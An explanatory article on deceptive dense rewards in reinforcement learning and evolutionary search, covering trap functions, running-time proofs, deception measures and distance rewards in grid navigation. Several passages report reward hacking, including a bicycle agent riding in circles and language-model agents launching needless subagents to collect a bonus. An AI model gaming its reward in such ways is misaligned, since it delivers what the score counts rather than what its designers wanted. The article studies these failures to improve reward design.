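# Deceptive dense rewards: how informative-looking rewards lead learners into local optima

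## What it means for a reward to be deceptive

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Someone has to choose the reward, which is difficult when the task is long. A robot rewarded only for finishing a job may never finish one by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often reward partial progress as well, but this sometimes makes learning harder. A reward is deceptive when its highest value lies at the goal but the improvements within the learner's reach lead away from it, so that the learner stops at a poor solution or takes far longer than it would have without the rewards for partial progress. The same problem arises in evolutionary computation, where the term "deception" dates back to the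 1980s.

### Agents, rewards and search

At each step the agent is in some state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and picks an action, such as a force to apply at each joint. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps states to actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is 30 steps away counts for about 0.42, less than an immediate reward of 1.

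Work on deceptive rewards often discusses two families of methods, Q-learning and policy-gradient learning. Q-learning estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state, and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient learning changes the policy's parameters in small steps toward higher expected reward. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, which no small change improves even though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

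An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones, and discards most of the rest. The score, called fitness, plays the same role as an agent's reward. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes the usual fitness function as a measure of progress towards an objective, which makes it much like a dense reward.

A dense reward scores partial progress, at many steps or for many outcomes. A sparse reward stays constant except when the task is done. In Reacher, a standard test, a simulated two-segment arm must touch a target. The reward is dense because it depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, which changes with every small movement. A sparse version would give 1 for touching the target and 0 otherwise.

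### A trap on a line

Take six positions in a row, and score them in two ways.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Sparse score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A learner starts at position 1, looks at its immediate neighbours, and moves only if the score goes up. Under the dense score it climbs to position 3 and stops, because both neighbours score 1. It never sees the 10, which is three steps away. A learner starting anywhere from position 1 to position 4 ends up at position 3, so these positions belong to position 3's basin of attraction. From position 5, the outcome depends on how the learner chooses its move. A learner that compares both neighbours goes on to the 10, while one that takes the first improvement it tries may move back towards position 3.

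With the sparse score, a learner that moves left or right at random until it finds a reward takes 25 steps on average to get from position 1 to position 6, so it would do better without the dense reward's hints than with them.

A position here can represent a place or an entire policy, whose neighbours are the policies that differ from it slightly. For policies, the picture is a simplification. There is no way round a dip on a line, but a network with thousands of adjustable weights can move in thousands of directions, so there may be a way round it.

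### Wrong optimum or misleading route

Many of the best-known stories about badly designed rewards are not about deceptive rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, though retellings tend to place the circles around the goal. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the half that led back.

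Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of a deceptive reward. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Now add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the pair gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair long enough collects more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

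In the other stock example, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. They credit the story to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who traced well-known "bugs" of this sort in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to added rewards that are not differences in a potential, a number assigned to each state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives a newer variant from robotics, in which a discounted reward for each increase in estimated progress gives the robot an incentive to reach a nearly finished state and linger there.

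The bicycle agent and the soccer robot each found behaviour that earns more of the written reward than the behaviour their designers intended. Neither got stuck in a local optimum. The reward's optimum was itself the wrong behaviour, so a better learner would only have found it sooner. Practitioners usually call this reward hacking.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and is rewarded for forward speed, learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that during random movement, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. It then found that a single burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward, and it learned to do that consistently too. On this account, once the robot was reliably upside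 down, shuffling along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Forward speed is a good reward for running, but the policy found improvements in an order that led it to a different way of moving.

Irpan's impression as a practitioner in 2018, not based on a count, was that poor local optima were much more common than reward hacking. *Keeping Your Distance*, a 2019 paper on goal-reaching tasks, reports that simple distance-to-goal rewards often fail because they leave learning vulnerable to local optima. Only this failure, where the optimum is right but the scores along the way mislead the learner, counts as deception here.

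Deceptive and misspecified rewards are hard to tell apart from the outside. In both cases, the reward rises during training and then levels off, and the agent ends up doing something absurd. The reward is deceptive if the intended solution would score higher than what the agent learned, and misspecified if it wouldn't. A designer can often check this by writing a controller by hand, or steering the robot through the task, and adding up the reward with the agent's discount factor. In the bicycle example, riding directly to the goal earns less reward than circling, so the reward needs repair and more exploration won't help. If a HalfCheetah on its feet outscores one on its back, the reward can stay and the search has to change.

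Applying the check sometimes changes how a case is classified. Irpan describes a robot arm that had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for the lifting stage depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over, which raises that face. Irpan classifies this as a faulty reward. But lifting the block would have raised its bottom face further, and completing the stack presumably earned still more, so the intended behaviour would probably have received the higher reward if the arm had ever managed it. On that reading, tipping the block is a local optimum, and the reward's global optimum is the intended behaviour.

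With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that takes a reward of 1 now over 10 in thirty steps has chosen correctly under its own objective, so it hasn't fallen into a trap. The check also requires a good solution, which a designer doesn't have for a hard new problem. It is easier to look for faults in the reward itself before training starts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks for that purpose and applies them to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars. Whether a reward will lead a learner into a local optimum is harder to tell in advance, because it depends on the learner.

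### The learner's share in deception

Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time. They call this definition intuitive and distinguish it from the traditional 1987 definition, which concerns how small pieces of a genome combine. They illustrate deception with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens on the fingers as they pull apart. To escape, a person must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards to anyone who measures progress by how far the fingers have come out.

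Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A score that is flat everywhere except for one spike would also defeat a reasonable algorithm, but only because it gives the search no direction. Lehman and Stanley then narrow the idea, saying that the population fails *because* it exploits the fitness score and that a deceptive objective function is one that misdirects the search. In this narrower sense, the dense score on the line of six positions is deceptive, while the sparse score is merely uninformative.

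The definition depends on what a reasonable algorithm can reach in a reasonable amount of time, which varies between algorithms. On the line, a learner that can try jumps of three positions reaches the 10 from position 3. A learner that occasionally accepts a worse score, as in simulated annealing, can cross the dip through the 1 and the 0. A learner that starts at position 6 is already at the 10. The scores are the same in every case, so deceptiveness is a property of a reward together with a learner, including the learner's starting point and step size.

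Recent theory on language models supports this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy-gradient learning in a simplified setting. They proved that the policy can shift probability towards mediocre answers, stalling learning near them for an arbitrarily long time. This can happen when the starting policy is more likely to produce the mediocre answer than the best one. They conclude that a reward can't be judged only by how far it departs from the true one, because its effect also depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm.

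Lehman and Stanley would partly disagree, because they locate the fault in the objective function, though they grant that the choice of representation, parameters and search operators affects how hard a problem is. They argue that simulated annealing and methods that keep a population diverse don't fix the objective function, and that these methods will also fail if local optima are everywhere. That is plausible for some tasks, and it is compatible with the view that deception is relative to the learner, since a reward may mislead one learner or every learner that anyone would think of trying. We can't determine which is the case from a single failed run.

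### Why designers use dense rewards at all

The short line makes random search look more effective than it usually is. On a line of 101 positions with a reward only at the far end, a learner that moves at random needs 10,000 steps on average to arrive, while one that follows a steadily rising score needs 100. Random search is even harder in most real tasks, because the agent can wander off in many more directions. Forbes and colleagues write that sparse rewards can potentially make learning prohibitively difficult for any classic algorithm, and they cite the video game Dota 2 as a complex environment where added rewards helped agents succeed.

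The gain from a dense reward is not always so large. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards for turning a crystal to a target orientation. Both gave 100 for success. The sparse reward otherwise subtracted 1 per step, while the dense reward also took account of the direction and size of each move. Over five training runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end.

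*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains language-model agents that delegate parts of a task to subagents. It compares a sparse reward, which gives every subagent the top-level agent's reward, with a dense reward, which scores each subagent on its own work. The dense reward was important for both training speed and the performance reached. However, an additional bonus in the same experiments, based on how many subagents succeeded, led the agent to launch many of them on easy, unnecessary jobs, a wrong optimum similar to the one in the bicycle example.

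Dense rewards can also take more computation than they save. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared them with a reward for the final answer alone in GRPO, a policy-gradient method for training language models. In one setup, a dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update. However, the dense rewards were less efficient per generated token and per hour of computing.

Language models often produce occasional correct answers before reinforcement learning begins, so a sparse reward can reinforce those answers. But a robot arm that moves at random almost never stacks one block on another. Irpan considered the obvious fix for the arm that tipped its block over, rewarding it only for a finished stack. Irpan wrote that this sometimes works, but that the task often becomes too hard to learn because the arm never gets a positive reward.

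## Trap functions and measures of deception

The robot arm that tipped its block over could move in too many ways for anyone to list them all and see where the reward led it. Researchers in evolutionary computation study the same difficulty on strings of zeros and ones, some so short that every score fits on one line. On these strings they can calculate exactly how a score misleads a learner and prove how long a given algorithm needs to recover.

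### Schemata and the three-bit problem

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that creates new strings from pairs of parent strings. Crossover joins segments of the parents, and mutation flips a few bits at random. John Holland, who originated the method, analysed it through patterns called schemata. A star in a schema stands for either value, so `0**` covers the four three-bit strings that start with 0. A schema's order is the number of bits it fixes. Every string of length l belongs to 2^l schemata, so scoring one string gives a little information about each of those schemata.

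According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm first finds low-order schemata with high average scores and then combines them into longer ones by crossover. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, describe a problem in which `0****` and `*0***` both score well. Each parent can supply one of the 0s, producing offspring that match `00***`, the best region. The algorithm finds low-order schemata first because the population contains many examples of them. About half of a random population matches `1****`, but when the strings are long, hardly any members match a pattern that fixes every bit.

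This only works if good short patterns are parts of good long ones. In a 1980 dissertation, Bethke constructed functions for which they aren't, and in 1987 David Goldberg named such functions deceptive. A function is deceptive in Goldberg's sense if the averages of its low-order schemata give misleading information about the longer patterns inside them. Yang's *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search* reproduces Goldberg's smallest complete example, which has three bits.

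| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Strings that start with 0 average (28 + 26 + 22 + 0)/4 = 19, and those that start with 1 average (14 + 0 + 0 + 30)/4 = 11. An algorithm that selects the first bit by average score will therefore favor 0. The same calculation for every other pattern of one or two bits gives the following averages.

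| Bits fixed | All zeros | All ones | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 11 | |
| Second | 17 | 13 | |
| Third | 16 | 14 | |
| First and second | 27 | 15 | 11 and 7 |
| First and third | 25 | 15 | 13 and 7 |
| Second and third | 21 | 15 | 13 and 11 |

Zeros win all six comparisons, yet the best string is 111. Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, called a function fully deceptive when all the lower-order comparisons lead towards the same wrong string, the deceptive attractor. Whitley also proved that the attractor must be the complement of the best string. If the correct value of any bit won its one-bit comparison, that comparison would lead towards the best string, and the function would not be fully deceptive.

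### Traps of any length

David Ackley's trap functions extend the idea to strings of any length L. The score depends only on u, the number of ones:

- f(u) = (a/z)(z − u) when u is at most z
- f(u) = (b/(L − z))(u − z) when u is greater than z

Here a is the score of the all-zeros string, b is the higher score of the all-ones string, and z is the number of ones at which the score is zero. Setting L = 4, a = 3, b = 4 and z = 3 gives the usual four-bit trap.

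| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A climber that checks all four neighbours and moves to the best one will reach 0000 from any string with at most two ones, and 1111 from any string with three. Eleven of the sixteen strings are therefore in the basin of 0000. Researchers build longer problems by joining several copies of the function and adding their scores. With ten copies, a random starting string has a (5/16)^10 chance, or about 1 in 113,000, of being in the basin of 1111 in every copy.

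How deceptive the trap is for a genetic algorithm also depends on the height of the peak. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) lists sufficient conditions for full deception. One of them, for a function whose best string is all ones, is that f(0) + f(1) is greater than f(L) + f(L − 1). The four-bit trap satisfies it, because 3 + 2 is greater than 4 + 0. If the score of 1111 rises from 4 to 10, the pattern `1***` averages 1.875 against 1.5 for `0***`, `11**` beats `00**`, and `111*` beats `000*`. The short patterns then all lead towards the right answer, so the function is no longer deceptive in Goldberg's sense. But the climber compares a string only with its neighbours, and those comparisons all come out as before, so it still ends at 0000 from eleven of the sixteen strings.

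### Waiting for several bits to flip at once

Lobo remarks in *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* that a search stuck at 0000 can still reach 1111 through small changes, though this is likely to take a very long time. The time needed depends on the algorithm. Theorists usually start with the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it flips each bit independently with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one.

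Suppose one block of k bits is all zeros and the rest of the string is already correct. If the algorithm flips only some of the k bits, the score falls and the algorithm rejects the change. It has to flip all k in the same step and leave the other n − k alone, which happens with probability (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k). The expected wait is the reciprocal, roughly e × n^k steps. For a string of 100 bits, that is about 27,000 steps when k = 2 and about 260 million when k = 4.

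A standard test problem called Jump isolates this step. Its score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left, then falls, and reaches its maximum only when every bit is one. For strings of length n = 10 with k = 3, seven ones score 10, eight score 2, nine score 1 and ten score 13. Doerr and Lutzeyer (2024) survey the proved running times in *Hyper-Heuristics Can Profit From Global Variation Operators*. Typical mutation-based algorithms that never accept a worse string need time proportional to n^k. Occasionally flipping many more bits than usual reduces this time by a factor that grows quickly with k, and using a population with ordinary crossover reduces it to about n^(k − 1).

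Accepting worse scores worked on the line of six positions but does badly on Jump. Doerr and Lutzeyer analysed an algorithm that flips one random bit at a time and, with some fixed probability, accepts the result regardless of its score. For gaps up to about the square root of n, they proved that it needs time of order at least n^(2k − 1)/(2k − 1)!, which grows faster than n^k for any fixed k of 2 or more. Earlier researchers had proved that the same algorithm needs only about n³ steps on a related problem, Cliff, for almost every gap width. On Cliff the score drops once and then climbs again towards the optimum, so one bad move is enough, whereas on Jump every step across the gap lowers the score further, so the algorithm has to accept several bad moves in a row while most of the available moves lead back. Doerr and Lutzeyer found that flipping each bit independently, as the (1+1) algorithm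 does, removes the disadvantage, because the algorithm can then cross the gap in a few moderate jumps.

A different kind of crossover does much better. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) studies an algorithm that first makes several copies of its string and flips the same large number of random bits in each. A copy that flips all k of the remaining zeros will normally score best, even though it also spoils many correct bits. The algorithm then crosses the best copy with the original, which can combine the k repaired bits from the copy with everything else from the original. Each of these two steps is much more likely to succeed than a single mutation that flips exactly the k zeros. An earlier proof had bounded the escape time by (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor exponential in k, so the power of n is half what mutation alone needs.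 Eremeev and Topchii tightened that bound by a factor of roughly 2^k for gaps that widen as n grows.

Jump has only one gap, but a search on the deceptive leading blocks problem runs into local optima repeatedly. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) extends the problem from blocks of two bits to blocks of any length k. Blocks are scored from left to right. Each block of all ones adds k until the first imperfect block, which adds k − 1 minus its number of ones. Later blocks add nothing. With k = 3, the string 111 000 101 scores 3 + 2 = 5. Changing the middle block to 010 lowers the score to 4, and only changing it to 111 raises the score.

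Benito and colleagues proved that the (1+1) algorithm takes on the order of n^(k + 1) steps on this problem, because it gets stuck in a number of blocks proportional to n and each escape takes about n^k steps. They also analysed two versions that run a hill-climber on every new string. The Lamarckian version keeps the improved string, so it needs to flip only k − 1 of the zeros and the hill-climber flips the last one. This reduces the total to order n^k steps.

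The Baldwinian version uses the climber only to compute a string's score, then keeps the string as it was before the climb. The climber turns any block with at most k − 2 ones, such as 000 or 001 when k = 3, into all zeros. These blocks therefore all receive the same score, and the algorithm can move freely among them. When it reaches a block with k − 1 ones, the climber completes the block and the score rises. The Baldwinian score thus replaces a misleading slope with a plateau, which is much easier to cross when it is only k bits wide. Each escape takes about n steps and the whole run about n², for any fixed block length.

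Each step of the Baldwinian version takes more evaluations, however. If every move of the climber requires n evaluations, the Baldwinian version needs on the order of n⁴ evaluations in total, while the other two need on the order of n^(k + 1). By this measure it is slower for k = 2, equal for k = 3 and faster from k = 4 upwards. Benito and colleagues also ran all three versions on graph problems not designed as traps. When the task was to find the largest set of unconnected vertices in big random graphs, the Baldwinian version averaged 42.1 vertices and the plain version 30.7. The local search there only removed conflicting vertices, though, so part of the gain may come from that repair rather than from escaping traps.

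Rankings of algorithms also change from one trap to another. With blocks of two bits, the Metropolis algorithm, which is simulated annealing at a constant temperature, solves deceptive leading blocks in time of order n². On Jump, according to Doerr and Lutzeyer, it takes exponentially long with at least constant probability. Parameters matter just as much. A proof that one population method needs exponential time on deceptive leading blocks depended on the population being too small. With better settings, the method takes about n² log n evaluations.

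Other traps are harder to escape. *Analysis of the (1+1)-EA-ES-Bilevel on Mixed Discrete-Continuous Optimization Problems with Interactions* (2026) proves that a simple evolutionary algorithm that starts in the trap takes exponential expected time to solve a problem with both bits and continuous variables, because improving the continuous variables alone can't get it out. The proof does not establish how often a random start leads into the trap. In the paper's experiments with at least 40 variables of each kind, all 100 runs entered the trap at every setting of a weight parameter up to 0.7. At 0.9, 75 of 100 runs did so with 100 variables of each kind. Theorists have also proved running times for quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour.

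### Learning which bits belong together

In a string of joined traps, the bits of one block matter only in combination. An algorithm given the positions of the blocks could change a whole block at a time, without relying on a lucky mutation. Ordinary crossover doesn't use this information. If it picks each bit of a four-bit block at random from a parent with 1111 and a parent with 0000, the child gets 1111 with probability 1/16, and most of the other possible children score 2 or less on that block.

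In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry measured the effect on two methods that evolve small programs. One used crossover, and the other estimated how often each component occurred in good programs and sampled each position independently. When every component contributed separately to the score, the number of evaluations both methods needed grew as a low power of the problem size. On joined three-bit traps, the growth looked exponential for both. These problems had at most 33 bits, so this is an experimental trend, not a proof. The parameters as printed would make the slope inside each trap flat, but the paper presumably measures the gap on another scale.

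Ondas and colleagues switched off mutation to isolate recombination, so their populations could only rearrange the bits they already contained, and selection steadily removed the 1s. With mutation, the (1+1) algorithm would need at most on the order of n³ log n time on three-bit traps, which is slow but not exponential.

Other algorithms try to discover the groups themselves, an approach called linkage learning. *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* (2025) describes one widely used design. The algorithm calculates the mutual information between each pair of positions in the population, which is how much knowing the value at one position helps predict the value at the other. It then clusters the positions into a tree of nested groups and makes new candidates by copying all of one group's values from a donor into a recipient.

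On a four-bit trap, this works because selection reveals which bits belong together. Among 160 random strings, about ten contain 1111 and ten contain 0000. If selection keeps only strings that score at least 3, only those two patterns remain, and any bit then predicts the other three perfectly. Copying all of 1111 into a string that has 0000 raises the score from 3 to 4 without passing through the low-scoring patterns in between. In a string of many traps, selection acts on the total score and the correlations are weaker, so the population has to be large enough to make them detectable and to contain a few good copies of every block.

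Yang's adaptive group mutation is simpler. It marks the positions where at least 85% of the population agrees and occasionally flips all of them together. On ten copies of the three-bit problem, a genetic algorithm found the best string in 86 of 100 runs with this addition and 31 without it. At a lower rate of ordinary mutation, it succeeded in 81 runs with the addition and 5 without, while at a high rate the addition made little difference. The method works because, by Whitley's theorem, flipping every settled bit produces the best string once a population has settled on the deceptive attractor. But it groups bits by how settled they are, regardless of whether they depend on each other. It is well suited to test functions whose best string is the complement of the trap, but a robot's reward is unlikely to have that shape.

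### Measuring deception in advance

All of these proofs begin with a known function. A designer with a new reward would prefer a number that warns of trouble. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed one in 1995. For each string in a sample, take its score f and its distance d from the best string, counted in differing bits. The fitness-distance correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two:

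r = cov(f, d) / (σ_f × σ_d)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. When the aim is to maximise the score, −1 is ideal, because the score then rises steadily as the distance shrinks. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, sets out the thresholds. A correlation of 0.15 or more marks a misleading problem, and −0.15 or less marks a straightforward one. Between these values the number decides nothing, and the analyst has to look for structure in a plot of score against distance.

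For the four-bit trap, the distance is 4 minus the number of ones. Over all sixteen strings, the mean score is 21/16, or 1.3125, the mean distance is 2, and the mean of their product is 3. The covariance is therefore 3 − 2 × 1.3125 = 0.375. The standard deviations are about 1.10 for the score and exactly 1 for the distance, so the correlation r is about +0.34, well inside the misleading range. Joining ten copies of the trap doesn't change r, because the covariance and both variances all grow tenfold. The three-bit problem has a correlation of about +0.32.

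The measure can be misleading for the trap with the higher peak. If 1111 scores 10, r drops to about −0.16, which counts as straightforward. That may be correct for a genetic algorithm, since the short patterns now favour ones, but the trap is as bad as before for a climber that flips one bit at a time.

Altenberg constructed a counterexample in the middle range. The score falls as the number of places where a 0 sits next to a 1 rises. Flipping every bit leaves the score unchanged but changes the distance from d to n − d, so the correlation must be zero. Altenberg also rescaled the score until the plot showed no pattern. By Jones's reasoning, the problem should then have been about as hard for a genetic algorithm as for random search. A genetic algorithm that used only crossover solved it in all of 200 runs with 24 bits, in 93% of runs with 32 bits and in 41% with 50 bits. The successful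 50-bit runs examined about a billionth of the possible strings. Since most 50-bit runs failed, the problem is "easy" only in comparison with random search.

Counting differing bits measures distance in terms of mutation, but Altenberg's algorithm searched by crossover. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of crossovers needed to reach the best solution, the correlation between fitness and distance predicted success. The probability that crossover produces a child fitter than both its parents also predicted success. Jones had already recommended basing distance on an algorithm's own operators. Even with such a distance, calculating the correlation requires knowing the best solution, which a designer usually doesn't.

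Ruggedness can be measured without knowing the optimum. The usual method is to take a random walk, flipping one bit at a time, and correlate the scores of strings along it. If the correlation stays high between strings many steps apart, the landscape is smooth. If it fades quickly, there are many small peaks and dips, and a search that follows the score is likely to have more trouble. But a smooth landscape can still lead a search away from the optimum. For a score that counts the ones in a 20-bit string, the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. It is almost exactly the same for a 20-bit trap that scores 19 minus the number of ones, except for 20 at all ones, because only one string in about a million breaks the pattern. The fitness-distance correlation, however, is −1 for the count and very nearly +1 for the trap.

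The number of local optima is no better guide to direction, since that trap has only two. Other deceptive problems can have many. Deb and colleagues describe a six-bit function with two global optima and twenty deceptive attractors. Joining five copies of it gives more than five million local optima, only 32 of which are global.

A reinforcement learning task can become harder for an agent moving at random even as its rewards become denser. This matters because people often judge difficulty by how frequent the rewards are. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the usual base reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and gave a reward. Blocking up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density from 3/101 to 3/97, and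 a random agent reached the goal less often as the density rose. The density changed by about a tenth of a percentage point and the map was made for the purpose, so the example proves only that this can happen. Researchers have measured separately, and more directly, how far random exploration can get.

Their second experiment is more informative. Several agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit, and at first they received no reward for crossing. Molinghen and Lenaerts then added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, delayed by zero to four steps, in a form that left the best policy unchanged. Density by their measure was the same for every delay, but over 30 training runs per setting, the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing. In another laser task without such rewards, two methods designed to discover subgoals did no better than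 a standard one. Density also doesn't reflect direction, so a reward for steps away from the goal can be as dense as one for steps towards it.

### The dispute over deception and difficulty

By 1991, some researchers thought that deception alone made problems hard. *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive* (Das and Whitley, 1991) makes this claim. The argument is that if a problem contains no deception, the winner of every one-bit comparison agrees with the best string. A learner could then estimate the average score of 0 and 1 at each position and choose the higher-scoring value. For a 100-bit string, this means estimating 200 averages instead of searching through 2^100 strings.

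The weak point is that estimating the averages can take too many samples. Take a 30-bit string that scores 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. At every position, strings with a 1 have a higher average score than strings with a 0, so the function is not deceptive in Whitley's sense. But the strings that start with 1 average only about two billionths, and a learner would have to sample around a billion strings to see one non-zero score. The function is uninformative, like the sparse reward on the line of six positions, and on a long string that is enough to make the problem hard.

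Grefenstette (1992) objected in *Deception Considered Harmful* that the usual analysis averages over all possible strings, while a genetic algorithm evaluates only the strings in its current population, which selection changes. In the three-bit problem, if a population has two copies of 000, one of 001 and one of 111, the pattern `0**` averages 27.3 and `1**` averages 30, which reverses their ranking over all strings even though the function is the same.

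Forrest and Mitchell ran new experiments on functions that Reiko Tanese had built as sums of 32 terms over 32-bit strings. In the version they studied, the sign of each term depended on whether the number of ones among eight chosen bits was odd or even. Knowing seven of the eight bits therefore gives no information about the term's sign, and crossover has no short patterns to combine. In 20 runs, a genetic algorithm never found the best string. It reached 88% of the best score on average, while a repeated hill-climber reached 95%.

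These functions can't be fully deceptive. Forrest and Mitchell proved that in every comparison at least one winner contains a best string, though others tied with it may not. They attributed the difficulty mainly to overlap, since 32 terms of eight bits each share 32 positions. To test this, they spread the terms over 128 bits, which reduced the overlap but made the space of strings vastly larger. The genetic algorithm then found the best string in 19 of 20 runs, and the hill-climber found it in all 20. They also noted that genetic algorithms easily solve some slightly deceptive problems, while non-deceptive "Royal Road" functions can be quite difficult for them.

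This is strong evidence against treating "deceptive" and "hard" as synonyms, at least when "deceptive" refers to schema averages. Jones and Forrest offered their correlation partly to replace deception as a measure of difficulty, and report that it classes easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive ones as difficult. Deception can still do harm, since the proven waiting times on Jump and deceptive leading blocks come from scores that fall on the way to the optimum.

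Forrest and Mitchell also objected to the focus on the single best string. On ten copies of the three-bit problem, a search that falls into every trap ends at all zeros and scores 280 out of 300, which many engineers would accept. On ten four-bit traps, the same failure scores 30 out of 40, or 30 out of 100 if each peak scores 10 instead of 4.

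## Distance-to-goal rewards and dead ends in navigation

A search that changes one bit at a time on the four-bit trap has to accept lower scores on its way from 0000 to 1111. A robot in a dead end has the same difficulty when its reward is minus the straight-line distance to its goal. Designers like this reward because they can compute it from the positions of the robot and the goal, without a map. The reward is highest at the goal, and in open space it rises all the way along a straight path there. Walls don't change where the reward is highest, but they can force the robot to take a path along which the reward sometimes falls.

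### A U-shaped wall on a small grid

On the map below, an agent starts at S and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. G is the goal, `#` is a wall, and D is the innermost cell of a U-shaped pocket.

```
column  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 3   S  .  .  D  #  .  G
row 2   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

At S the reward is −6. Three steps to the right raise it to −5, −4 and −3 and bring the agent to D. The only move from D leads back to −4, so D is a local optimum. The walking distance, which is the number of steps on the shortest open route, was 10 at S and is 11 at D. The agent has gained reward at every step and ended up further from the goal than it began. This is the shortest way out:

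| Step | Column, row | Straight-line distance | Walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3 (D) | 3.00 | 11 |
| 1 | 3, 3 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 5.00 | 9 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 5.10 | 8 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 5.39 | 7 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 4.47 | 6 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 3.61 | 5 |
| 7 | 5, 5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 8 | 6, 5 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 9 | 6, 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 10 | 6, 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 7, 3 (G) | 0.00 | 0 |

The agent must take four steps in a row that lower its reward, and its reward does not exceed the old value of −3 until the seventh step. Each extra cell of depth in the pocket adds another step that lowers the reward. Starting from 8 of the 28 open cells, an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward ends at D.

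A reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward, so a few low-reward steps need not stop it. If it receives the reward after every step until it reaches the goal, the whole detour gives a total of about −35, while waiting at D gives −3 per step, so leaving is better in any episode of 12 steps or more. The optimal policy therefore reaches the goal, but the reward is deceptive because the agent can't easily discover that policy. If the agent breaks off the detour after one to six steps, it ends on a cell with a lower reward than D, and a policy that has learned to move right whenever it can will rarely go further.

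A reward equal to minus the walking distance to the goal creates no local optimum at a dead end. From any cell with a route to the goal, the first step of the shortest route reduces that distance by exactly one, so some neighbour is always better. But computing the distance requires knowing where the walls are.

### Potential fields and navigation functions

Robot designers ran into this problem in systems that did no learning. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved a robot arm as if forces acted on it. The goal attracts the arm, and each obstacle repels it with a force that grows without limit near the obstacle's surface and vanishes beyond a set distance. The sum of these influences is an artificial potential field, and the arm moves downhill in it. Because the arm doesn't need a planned path, Khatib's controller could update its commands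 225 times a second on the computers of the time.

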